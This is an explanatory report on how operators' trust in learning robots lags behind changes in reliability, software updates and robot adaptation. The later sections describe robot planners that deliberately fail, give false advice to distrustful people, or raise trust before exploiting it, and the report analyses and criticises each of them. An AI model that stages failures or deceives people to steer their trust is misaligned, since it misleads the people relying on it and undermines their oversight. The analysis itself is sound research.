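An operator's evidence about a learning robot can go out of date. A judgement that was correct over a hundred missions may describe an earlier version of the robot, or conditions that no longer apply.

### New terrain and new enemy tactics

A robot can become less trustworthy even if its software stays the same. A detector that finds people easily in open country may do badly in a town, and an enemy who has seen it at work may put out decoys. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, list changes in surroundings, sensor noise and cyberattacks among the reasons automation's reliability changes in the field. An operator can see fog and allow for it, but may learn of decoys or tampering only through the robot's errors, because the enemy hides them.

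An enemy could also exploit the robot's good record by holding back the decoys until after weeks of correct detections. Soldiers will then trust the robot most, even though the decoys have made it unreliable.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer model of a person who searches drone images with an automated assistant. The simulated person recalls similar past cases to decide whether to use the assistant. The model's internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to what real people reported, and the model can predict how trust responds to changed surroundings and to some kinds of enemy intrusion.

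### How long trust lags behind

The Beta model gives an idea of how slowly trust might follow a change in the robot. In this model, trust is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where each success adds to *a* and each failure adds to *b*. Suppose both start at 1, as they do in *Learning to Lie* (2025), which extends the model to several people working with one AI. The robot then gets 90 of 100 tasks right. If the operator weights successes and failures equally, adding 1 for each, *a* is now 91 and *b* is 11, so trust is 0.89, almost exactly the robot's success rate of 0.90.

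Now the robot's true success rate falls to 60 per cent. After *n* more tasks, the operator's expected trust is

(91 + 0.6*n*) / (102 + *n*)

Trust drops below 0.7 only after about 196 more tasks, by which time the robot has failed about 78 times. Orlando's whole police department would take nearly two months to make 196 drone flights at the rate it flew in its trial. A longer good record makes the lag longer. If the robot had first done 1,000 tasks rather than 100 tasks at 90 per cent success, the same fall in trust would take nearly 2,000 more tasks.

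An operator who counts failures double reacts much sooner. After the first 100 tasks, *a* is 91 and *b* is 21, so trust is 0.81, about nine points too low. Trust then drops below 0.7 about 34 tasks after the robot gets worse. Giving failures extra weight therefore makes trust less accurate while the robot is steady but helps the operator notice a decline sooner. That may be a good trade-off for a soldier whose life depends on the robot finding a gunman.

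The comparison somewhat overstates the second operator's advantage, because that operator's trust starts closer to 0.7 and is falling towards a lower level. The difference is only 80 tasks against 102 when measured by how long trust takes to get halfway to its final level. The second operator's trust should also stop falling at 0.60, but it passes that level after about 100 tasks and continues towards 0.43.

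### Forgetting old results

Another way to react faster is to let old results fade. Psychologists call the simplest formula for this the delta rule:

new trust = old trust + *α* × (result − old trust)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *α* sets how far trust moves each time. With *α* at 0.05, a success raises trust from 0.90 to 0.905 and a failure lowers it to 0.855. A result from 50 tasks ago counts for about 8 per cent as much as the latest one. If the robot's success rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, expected trust drops below 0.7 after 22 tasks and settles around 0.60. This decline is the same whether the good record was 100 tasks long or 1,000.

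The trust of an operator who forgets old results never becomes steady. Even if the robot keeps succeeding 90 per cent of the time, this operator's trust will typically be about five percentage points too high or too low, because it depends mostly on the last few dozen results. An operator who remembered everything would be off by about three points after 100 tasks, and by less as the record grew. Forgetting also discards rare but useful experience. If the operator saw the robot fail in snow last winter, their trust may no longer reflect that failure when it next snows.

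People seem to forget too, though in a less orderly way. Strickland and colleagues tested several formulas on data from 240 students, who had classified ships with the help of an automated adviser in three earlier experiments. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In all but one of the eight groups, the adviser's reliability changed partway without warning. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but never fully caught up, and the latest result strongly affected them. The Beta model with equal weights best described at most 9 per cent of students in any group, counting only those whose data clearly favoured one formula.

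The formula that did best overall runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. A person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. In the group whose adviser was 90 per cent reliable at first, the average values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the gap that triggers a switch. With those values, an estimate of 0.90 falls to 0.87 after one failure and 0.38 after a second failure in a row, then returns to 0.85 after the next success. The example shows how two unlucky results could look like a collapse of trust, although the averages don't necessarily describe any one student.

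Other students hardly reacted. In one group, the adviser's reliability fell from 90 to 70 per cent for 40 ships and then recovered, so it made 12 errors in that stretch instead of 4. A formula with no learning best described 47 per cent of the students whom the researchers could clearly classify.

Average changes in trust can hide how often people's reports don't change. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that after each result, people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy moved on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, would require. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the data, which came from 240 people, and finds that 67.3 per cent of the reports didn't change at all. The rest moved about 95 per cent as far as the rule would require. People may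 still have learned something when their reports stayed the same, since they round their answers and get tired of moving a slider. But commanders should expect many operators to report the same trust after most results and then change it substantially, rather than adjust it steadily.

### When reliability changes during a task

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot that became unreliable at different points in the run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as when and how often they switched between autonomy modes. But their trust was tied more strongly to their own actions, which the formulas above leave out, than to the robot's performance.

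People can find it difficult to notice that a robot has changed. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), 20 people in virtual reality watched a simulated robot sort objects into two bins. They were poor at detecting changes in how often it chose the right bin, even though the task was very simple.

People may also change how much they use a machine without changing how much they say they trust it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Each person gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Trust ratings stayed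 flat in both groups. But when the aid disagreed with people, they became slightly more willing to switch to its answer as it improved and slightly less willing as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

That difference might arise even if people did not detect the change and knew nothing about the aid's accuracy. A perfect aid disagrees with a person only when the person is wrong, which probably happens most often on images the person was unsure about. A poor aid also contradicts people when they are right and confident, so they might switch to its answer less often.

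### Learning between missions

When a vehicle such as RACER's retrains between missions, soldiers have to judge whether the retraining helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this kind of judgement with a simulated agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Over five rounds, 280 people corrected the agent's moves. After each round, the system chose a new version of the agent from a pre-trained set to match the corrections. In a group that received every update automatically, 35 per cent of updates failed to improve the agent's average score over 18 test grids.

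The other participants, who had been warned that updates could make the agent worse, watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Those who watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected chose correctly for only 42.0 per cent of harmful updates, which is worse than chance. Those who watched the grid where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly for 72.7 per cent.

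However, people found the familiar grid better for seeing how their corrections had changed the agent. Similarly, a vehicle crew might be pleased to watch a retrained vehicle climb the slope where it got stuck last week, but learn little about what it now does elsewhere. To find a more revealing demonstration, someone has to run the old and new versions in many settings beforehand, which is much easier on a grid than on a training area.

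### Telling operators that a robot learns

People often assume that machines can't learn from mistakes, which makes a single error look like a permanent defect. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) report seven studies of this assumption in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. They increased trust by showing people a record of improving performance or by giving the algorithm a name that suggested learning. They also describe a 2021 experiment by Berger and colleagues in which people forecast the number of calls to a call centre and were more likely to rely on an algorithm after watching it improve.

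People may also trust a robot more than it deserves because it is described as "learning". In *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users*, people tended to prefer a robot that learned, and they rated its capabilities higher even when it performed worse. A supplier could get the same benefit by advertising a robot as adaptive.

An operator who knows that a robot learns should rely less on its past successes, as well as its past failures, to predict what it will do. Reich and colleagues had good reason to concentrate on failures, because they were studying consumers who dismissed useful algorithms. For a soldier who already relies on a robot, outdated successes are the greater risk. Telling that soldier "This vehicle was retrained last night and nobody has tested it on mud" would probably help more than saying "this vehicle learns".

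### Software updates that break expectations

An update can make a machine more accurate on average and still make its user worse at working with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps following its advice for these patients.

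Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if it introduces no errors where the user relies on the system. More exactly, whenever the user trusts the system on a case and the old version was right, the new version must be right too. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so the paper also defines a score that doesn't depend on the user:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

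A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this score. Suppose a detector improves from 80 to 85 correct answers in every 100. All 15 of the new version's errors could be on cases the old version got right. The new version would then be right on only 65 of those 80 cases, for a score of 65/80, or 0.81.

To see how updates affect people, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to check 150 objects for defects with an AI adviser. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the answer computed perfectly, but then they earned nothing. The adviser was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so always accepting its advice would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares.

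After 75 objects, an update raised the adviser's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some workers, the new errors fell within the old pattern, so the adviser might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than people whose adviser never changed. For others, the adviser began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. They earned less than people who had kept the old, less accurate adviser, because what they had learned about the old version now misled them and they had to learn its weak points again. Yet by then, anyone who accepted all of the adviser's advice would have made an average of 1 cent per object.

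Ordinary training does not prevent an updated program from making mistakes that the old version did not make. Bansal and colleagues trained programs on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The later versions were all more accurate by the usual measure, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the new version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases that the old version had got right.

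The proposed remedy changes what the developer asks the training process to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right

The penalty in effect counts an error twice if the old program got that case right, and a larger *λ* makes the error count more. In the tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility meant losing much more. Versions of the penalty that trained the new program to imitate the old one did worse, since the old program was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable.

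This penalty would still need refinement for a robot because it weights every lost answer equally. A detector that starts missing gunmen is far more dangerous than one that starts raising false alarms.

### Work on updates since 2019

When an updated system gets something wrong that its predecessor got right, researchers now usually call it a "negative flip", and recent work finds that these flips are still common. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied real updates to small language models, the kind of software that could let soldiers give robots orders in ordinary words. Five updates within the same model families raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor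 had solved.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs of these failures as they happened. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, but on programming and harder mathematics, also comparing the two versions' probabilities often helped. They then tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three cases they describe, by 1.8 points, because going back also loses answers that the new version gets right.

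Other researchers try to prevent the losses. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) does this for image classifiers by preserving the right answer's margin over the alternatives, so that small shifts in training are less likely to overturn it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many previously correct answers a program gives up as it learns to decline questions it can't answer. A robot might need the same limit, since a detector becomes less useful if it starts reporting "unsure" about people it used to find.

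Training penalties don't help when a new part comes from somewhere else. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts, query by query, the new failures that occur when an independently trained search component replaces an old one. Similarly, an army that buys a replacement detector from another supplier could compare the two detectors' errors but not retrain the new one.

These later papers focus on lost answers, so Bansal and colleagues' experiment remains the more direct evidence about how an update affects the person using the system. But the experiment was a game with abstract objects. Soldiers and police officers may notice a new pattern of errors sooner than the players did, because they know what a person or a car looks like, or later, because they seldom find out that the robot was wrong.

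### When the robot gets better

Trust can also lag behind improvement, so operators may under-use a robot that has become good. Most retraining is meant to improve the robot and often does, so this is a serious objection to worrying only about over-trust. It also complicates the case for giving failures extra weight. The table shows how many tasks it takes after a change for expected trust to cross 0.7, using the same starting values and 100 earlier tasks for the first two columns.

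| Change in success rate | Equal weights | Failures count double | Forgetting, *α* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to 60% | 196 | 34 | 22 |
| 60% to 90% | 52 | 296 | 8 |

The operator who notices a decline in 34 tasks needs 296 to recognise an improvement. Forgetting helps in both directions, at the price of unsteady trust. (Improvement looks quicker than decline in two of the columns only because 0.7 is closer to 60 per cent than to 90.)

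Trust may not recover even after many tasks. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which an aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials, yet trust fell. Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation* describes a similar result. People can usually keep some trust in automation that is right more than 70 per cent of the time, but those whose aid started below that level didn't regain trust when it improved past it.

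People may keep using the improved aid even when they rate their trust in it as low. In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, people's performance rose with the aid's accuracy, so they were probably still taking its advice. But they saw a recommendation on every trial whether they wanted one or not, whereas a squad can choose to leave its robot in the truck.

An update can produce both errors in the same person. The doctor with the new 98 per cent system trusts it too much on elderly patients and may trust it too little on the patients it used to get wrong. Telling the doctor to trust the system more, or less, across all patients would make one of these errors worse, so the doctor needs to know which patients the change affects.

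## How robots adapt to their operators

A robot can change to suit one person, for example by learning what that person cares about or by responding to their mood, whereas a software update changes it in the same way for everyone. This accommodation to one person often raises trust, but the robot may not deserve the extra trust, since people may trust a robot more just because it agrees with them or seems friendly.

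### Learning a soldier's priorities

The program in Bhat and Shi's house search goes through the same steps at each door:

1. It takes the drone's scan, combines it with its own prior information and estimates the chance of a gunman.
2. It predicts how likely the soldier is to follow each possible recommendation.
3. It makes a recommendation.
4. It observes whether the soldier calls the armoured robot or goes in alone.
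5. It revises its estimate of how much the soldier values health relative to time.

The program scores each choice with a reward function:

reward = −*w* × health cost − (1 − *w*) × time cost

The weight on health, *w*, ranges from 0 to 1 and may differ between the soldier and the program. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the same task with a penalty of 10 for meeting a gunman unprotected and 10 for waiting for the armoured robot. If *d* is the chance of a gunman, going in alone has an expected reward of −10*wd*, and calling the robot has a reward of −10(1 − *w*). Calling the robot is better whenever *w* is above 1/(1 + *d*), which is 0.67 if there is an even chance of a gunman.

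Suppose a careful soldier has a *w* of 0.8 and a hurried one has a *w* of 0.5. At a house with an even chance of a gunman, the careful soldier's expected reward is −4 for going in alone and −2 for calling the robot. For the hurried soldier, the expected rewards are −2.5 and −5, respectively.

People don't always pick the option that suits them best, so the program converts these rewards into probabilities:

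*q* = e^(*κR*) / (e^(*κR*) + e^(*κR′*))

*R* and *R′* are the expected rewards of the first and second options, and *q* is the chance that the soldier would choose the first without advice. The soldier chooses more consistently as *κ* rises, and at random when *κ* is zero. With *κ* at 1, as in the simulation, the careful soldier would call the robot 88 per cent of the time and the hurried one 8 per cent.

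The program then allows for trust. If *t* is the soldier's trust, from 0 to 1, the chance that the soldier follows a recommendation is

*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*

The soldier either takes the advice on trust or ignores it and decides independently, in which case they may still choose the recommended option. Suppose trust is 0.5 and the program recommends going in alone. The careful soldier follows the recommendation with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56, and the hurried soldier with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.96.

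After seeing the soldier's choice, the program updates its belief about *w* with Bayes' rule:

new belief in *w* ∝ chance of this choice if the weight is *w* × old belief in *w*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The real program assigns probabilities across the whole range of *w*, but two candidate values are enough to show the effect. Suppose the program starts with equal probabilities for the careful and hurried soldiers. Its average estimate of *w* is 0.65, just under the threshold, so it recommends going in alone. If the soldier refuses and calls the robot, the probability that the soldier is careful rises to 92 per cent, because a careful soldier would refuse 44 per cent of the time and a hurried one only 4 per cent. The estimate of *w* rises to 0.78, and at the next house with the same danger the program recommends the robot. If the soldier accepts instead, the probability that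 the soldier is careful falls to 37 per cent.

The program learns least from soldiers who trust it most. With trust at 0.9, the careful soldier would accept the same advice 91 per cent of the time and the hurried one 99 per cent, so an acceptance lowers the program's estimate of the chance that the soldier is careful only from 50 to 48 per cent. A careful soldier who over-trusts the program may therefore keep receiving reckless advice, because following it gives the program little evidence of what the soldier cares about.

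The method can also infer the wrong priorities when a person holds a mistaken belief. A soldier who thinks the drone exaggerates danger might enter houses alone even when the program predicts a gunman. The program would infer that the soldier cares little about health and recommend going in alone more often, although the soldier cares a great deal about health and has misjudged the drone.

### What adapting changed

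Bhat and Shi compared the adapting program, which adopts the soldier's priorities, with two that keep their own. One learns the soldier's priorities only to predict trust and behaviour, and the other assumes that the soldier shares its priorities. Each student carried out three 40-house missions, one with each program, in an order that varied between students.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the program began with a good estimate of people's priorities, drawn from earlier participants at the same university. In the second, with 24 other students, the program began with no such estimate and treated every value of *w* as equally likely.

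| Measure | Doesn't learn | Learns but keeps its own priorities | Adopts the student's priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
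| **No good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Without a good starting estimate, the adapting program did much better on every measure except performance. Students trusted it more, followed it more often, intended to rely on it more and found the work less demanding. They also felt less frustrated and thought they were doing better. Their actual performance, scored by weighting their remaining health and time by their own stated priorities, was not significantly higher. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* reports that trust and team performance both improve when the robot adapts, but the published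 statistics support only the claim about trust.

Adapting didn't help when the program began with a good estimate. Trust was almost the same for all three versions, and students intended to rely on the adapting program less than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments made it seem less predictable. They may be right, but the difference in intended reliance was the only significant one among many measures and could be due to chance.

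The second experiment may also overstate the benefit of adapting, because the two programs that didn't adapt were poor partners. In a forerunner with 12 students, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) gave the programs that didn't adapt a neutral starting weight. If the later experiment did the same, these programs valued health and time about equally, while most students cared more about health, so much of the programs' advice would have looked reckless. The program in the first experiment earned a trust score of 0.73 without learning about the individual, so an army that already knows roughly what its soldiers care about may get most of the benefit from a sensible fixed setting.

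The effect of mismatched priorities also depends on the level of danger. In Bhat and colleagues' 2024 simulation, a mismatch reduced trust in the program only a little when 30 per cent of houses held a gunman, but a lot when 70 per cent did. The experiment with no good starting estimate had gunmen in 23 of 40 houses, enough danger for a mismatch to noticeably affect trust. Adapting might make little difference on a quiet patrol.

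Matching priorities did not guarantee trust, even in the simulation. Trust was generally low when the soldier and the program were both extremely cautious. The program recommended the armoured robot because that was the better choice given the odds, but the simulated soldier judged the advice by what was actually in the house. Whenever a house was empty, the program seemed too cautious to the soldier.

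### An attentive robot dog

A robot can also adapt to a person by paying attention to them, without learning anything about their priorities. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search an outdoor area 30 metres square for ten cubes with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot weighing about 15 kilograms. Only five of the cubes carried symbols the students needed to decipher a two-word message. The student and the robot took turns searching.

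The researchers varied whether the robot dog was competent and whether it was attentive, giving four groups. A competent dog found useful cubes, while an incompetent one found only one and otherwise came back with useless cubes or none. An attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the student found a useless one. An inattentive dog stayed away and did not react. A hidden researcher controlled the dog remotely, so it was not adapting by itself.

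Afterwards the students solved nine visual puzzles, each with four possible answers. The dog walked to its recommended answer before the student chose. It was right on the first three, which were easy, and wrong on five of the harder ones. The researchers counted how often students picked the same wrong answer as the dog.

Students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as students who had worked with a competent one. Those with the incompetent and inattentive dog followed them less often. The pattern was stronger in the questionnaire. In interviews, 68 per cent of students with the incompetent, attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities, against 30 per cent of those with the incompetent, inattentive one. One student excused the dog's mistakes by saying, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time".

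The students had noticed when the dog was bad at the job, rating the incompetent dogs 5.5 on average on a nine-point scale of competence and the competent ones 7.0. Before both tasks, the researchers had also told them that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. Neither the students' own judgment nor this warning cancelled the effect of the dog's attention.

Competence also misled people. Students whose dog was good at finding cubes followed its wrong answers to abstract puzzles, even when the dog had ignored the students. Finding cubes is no evidence of skill at such puzzles. The students carried trust over from one function to another, which is a failure of functional specificity. A police officer could make the same error by trusting a drone's plate reader because the drone flies well.

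Manor and colleagues suggest that attentive behaviour could keep people's trust in an adaptive robot while it is still learning and makes errors. That might suit a warehouse, where people would otherwise give up on a robot that will soon improve. But a soldier searching for a gunman most needs to check the robot while it is still learning, and attentive behaviour such as a happy dance would make the soldier less likely to do so.

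These findings come from one robot and two harmless tasks, and the difference in how often students followed the wrong answers was only borderline significant. A soldier injured because their own side's robot made a mistake may be less forgiving than a student who loses a point on a puzzle.

### A robot that offers encouragement

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a Misty II, a small robot that ran without a hidden operator. Its software handled speech, tracked progress and estimated people's mood. Twenty-nine people each worked with one of two versions of it to find a missing robot.

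In the first task, participants identified a culprit among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions that only the robot could answer. In the second, they worked out the missing robot's location from technical logs. Misty could suggest ways to read the logs but did not have the solution. The neutral version of Misty answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. The responsive version also offered help when someone seemed stuck, acknowledged frustration and gave encouragement.

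Heron and Lau's main analysis left out five people whose sessions failed because the robot could not understand their speech. Among the other 24, average trust was 39 out of 100 with the neutral robot and 67 with the responsive one. On a second questionnaire, the averages were 59 and 77. Average accuracy was 60 per cent with the neutral robot and 66 per cent with the responsive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

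The responsive robot may have deserved some of the extra trust people placed in it. It gave helpful guidance in 84 per cent of exchanges and unhelpful contributions in 2 per cent, compared with 68 and 8 per cent for the neutral robot. Nine of its 14 partners found the culprit, compared with three of the neutral robot's ten, but the groups were too small to show whether that difference is real. In the second task, the responsive robot's partners did worse at identifying the right zone, with four of 14 correct compared with five of ten.

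When Heron and Lau restored the five failed sessions, the estimated gain in trust fell from roughly 13–15 points to about 7, and the data became consistent with no gain. The robot can't adapt to someone it can't understand, and excluding those sessions may have exaggerated the effect, because the way a robot talks could influence whether communication breaks down.

The responsive robot encouraged people, reasoned aloud, said "we" more often and talked more than the other version, so it's impossible to tell which of these differences raised trust. Heron and Lau also assigned some people to a version based on the next free slot rather than at random. They call the study a pilot, and it is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

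### Service or agreement

Accommodation serves operators if it helps them achieve their goals. A trust score doesn't measure this, but one can consider how operators would have done without the robot's help. In the house search, they would probably have done about as well. Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance stayed flat because students could see the drone's scan and the search times, and so could decide for themselves. The students acted much the same with all three programs, and only the adapting one learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

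Such a program still has benefits. Students who worked with it reported less effort and frustration, which could also help a soldier who must make 40 decisions under stress. Shared priorities can also make disagreement more informative. If the program weighs health and time as the soldier does but still advises against going in, it probably has information about the house that the soldier lacks. A soldier who knows that the program has different priorities can't tell whether its warning reflects danger or just excessive caution.

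This benefit depends on the program adapting its priorities but not its estimate of danger, as Bhat and Shi's program is built to do. A program designed only to get soldiers to agree with it could learn to report less danger to those who like to hurry, and they would probably trust it more.

Bhat and colleagues point out that one person's values may not be the best ones for the team's task. A soldier who always waits for the armoured robot may delay a squad under fire elsewhere, and one who always rushes may leave the squad with a casualty to carry. A commander might reasonably set the same weight on health for everyone, or let the program adapt it only within limits. Bhat and colleagues likewise propose looking for a middle ground between full alignment with the operator's values and none, especially with extremely cautious people.

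Priorities also change during a mission. The program treats the weight a soldier gives to health as fixed, but a soldier with two minutes left may rightly take risks that would have been foolish at the start. After 35 houses of careful choices, the program would be slow to adjust to the change. In the University of Michigan's announcement, Bhat says the next step is to drop the assumption that the weight is fixed.

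*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to an AI weighs how well its values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions are open to it. Even perfect agreement on values would therefore not be enough to justify handing over a decision. A program whose priorities match a soldier's can still misread a scan and send the soldier into a room with a gunman. A program with a better detector might be the safer adviser, even if its priorities matched the soldier's less closely.

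### Planning that includes trust

Some robots use an estimate of a person's trust to decide how to act. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a planner that does this for a robot arm clearing a table with a person. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it infers it from the person's behaviour. It then predicts how each possible action would change that trust and picks the actions that should give the best team result over the whole task. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

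Bhat and Shi write that the robot builds trust by starting with easy objects, then moves to harder ones once the person is less likely to interrupt. Chen and colleagues tested the method with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. They found that maximising trust did not always lead to the best performance, and that the robot sometimes adjusted the person's trust by failing on purpose.

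A robot's planner may select a deliberate failure because a person who trusts the robot completely won't step in when it reaches for something it is likely to drop. If the robot first drops something unbreakable, the person will watch more closely. This may make the person's trust better calibrated, but it does so by misrepresenting what the robot can do. Telling the person "I often drop glasses" would be more honest and break fewer things. It would also be more precise, since a staged failure lowers trust in everything the robot does.

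Other planners build up a person's trust before relying on it. Bhat and Shi describe one by Zahedi and colleagues for cases where the person's mistaken beliefs about the surroundings make the best plan look wrong. While trust is low, the robot follows a worse plan that makes sense to the person. Once trust is high enough, it switches to the better plan. This could help a squad whose map is out of date. But it depends on the robot being right about who is mistaken. If the robot is wrong, it relies on the person's trust just when their doubts would be most useful.

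### When false advice is the best policy

Guo and colleagues simulated a robot that scans each of 15 sites and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before going in. The robot assumes that the person follows its advice with a probability equal to the person's trust in it, and otherwise does the opposite. Guo and colleagues call this the reverse psychology model.

If a robot expects a threat and honestly recommends gear, a person whose trust is 0.2 puts it on with a probability of only 0.2. If the robot recommends "no gear", that probability rises to 0.8. In the simulation, when a threat is certain, the combined penalty in health and time is 61 points with gear and 110 without it. The expected penalty is therefore 100 points for honest advice and 71 for false advice. A planner that only minimises the mission's expected penalty will give the false advice.

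The false advice also reinforces itself, because a person who finds a threat after the robot recommended no gear counts this as a failure and trusts the robot even less. That makes the person's contrary response more predictable, which helps the planner. In the simulation, very low trust was nearly as useful to the robot as very high trust. When trust was around 0.5, the robot tended to lower it, because failures move trust faster than successes do. When trust started at 0.33 and the robot's detector was accurate, trust fell to 0.22 on average, and the team scored slightly better than one that started at 0.67.

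The result depends on assuming that distrustful people do the opposite of what they hear. When Guo and colleagues simulated people who instead ignore advice they distrust and use their own judgement, a robot that expected this did not manipulate anyone. A calculation with Bhat and Shi's formula, which also assumes that people fall back on their own judgement, shows why. Recommending an option instead of its alternative raises the chance that the person takes it by *t*, their level of trust. This is never negative, so honestly recommending an option can't immediately make the person less likely to take it. Under reverse psychology, the change is 2*t* − 1, which is negative whenever trust is below 0.5.

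Real people probably ignore advice they distrust at times and do the opposite at other times, and a robot that guesses wrong can do harm. In simulations with the same low starting trust, the team scored −711 when the robot correctly assumed that the person would ignore distrusted advice. The team scored −809 when the robot wrongly assumed that the person would do the opposite, because the robot then gave false advice and some people followed it.

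To correct the manipulation, Guo and colleagues add a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its advice leads to a gain in trust:

total reward = mission reward + *λ* × (1 if trust rises, 0 if not)

The bonus *λ* shrinks during the mission, from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the fifteenth. Early honesty therefore earns the robot more points, and in most situations it gives correct advice while several sites remain. By the last site, the bonus has almost vanished and the robot manipulates again, so a soldier would be least able to rely on its honesty there.

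The bonus can also worsen the team's score when trust starts low. When people did the opposite of advice they distrusted, the bonus worsened the score from −768 to −833, and trust ended at 0.35, barely above where it started. When people merely ignored advice they distrusted, the bonus improved the score from −809 to −763.

A deeper weakness is that the bonus rewards trust rather than honesty. In the simulation, rewarding trust also encourages honesty, because trust rises only if the advice turns out to be correct. But if a robot could also raise trust by following people around and dancing, as the robot dog did, the bonus would reward that too. Requiring the robot to always report its best estimate would avoid both this problem and the relapse at the last site, though the robot would sometimes have to let a distrustful person make a bad choice.

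Bhat and colleagues say that their model of behaviour removes the manipulation problem without a bonus as long as the person and the robot share values. A program that predicts a soldier's reactions but pursues different goals could still benefit from pleasing the soldier now so that the soldier follows it later. In the house search, the version that learned students' priorities but kept its own was in this position. Knowing their priorities gained it almost no trust, but it had only two options to recommend.

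### In the Moment: delegating to an AI with the same priorities

The largest military effort to match AI to individual people concerns medical triage, or deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, In the Moment, it noted that two experienced leaders may make different decisions in the same situation when there is no single right answer. The programme aims to measure how closely an algorithm matches a trusted human decision-maker. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents this alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust.

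The work starts with a test of the medic's priorities. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how far a medic favours patients from their own unit
- personal safety, or how much a medic protects themselves during triage
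- search or stay, or whether a medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating the current ones

The AI then has to decide as a person with those scores would. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a version in which a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute. A simple calculation then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the person's scores.

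*ALIGN* (2025), which presents software for this kind of alignment, describes a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt. An AI without special instructions treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. An AI instructed to give high weight to what each person morally deserves treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

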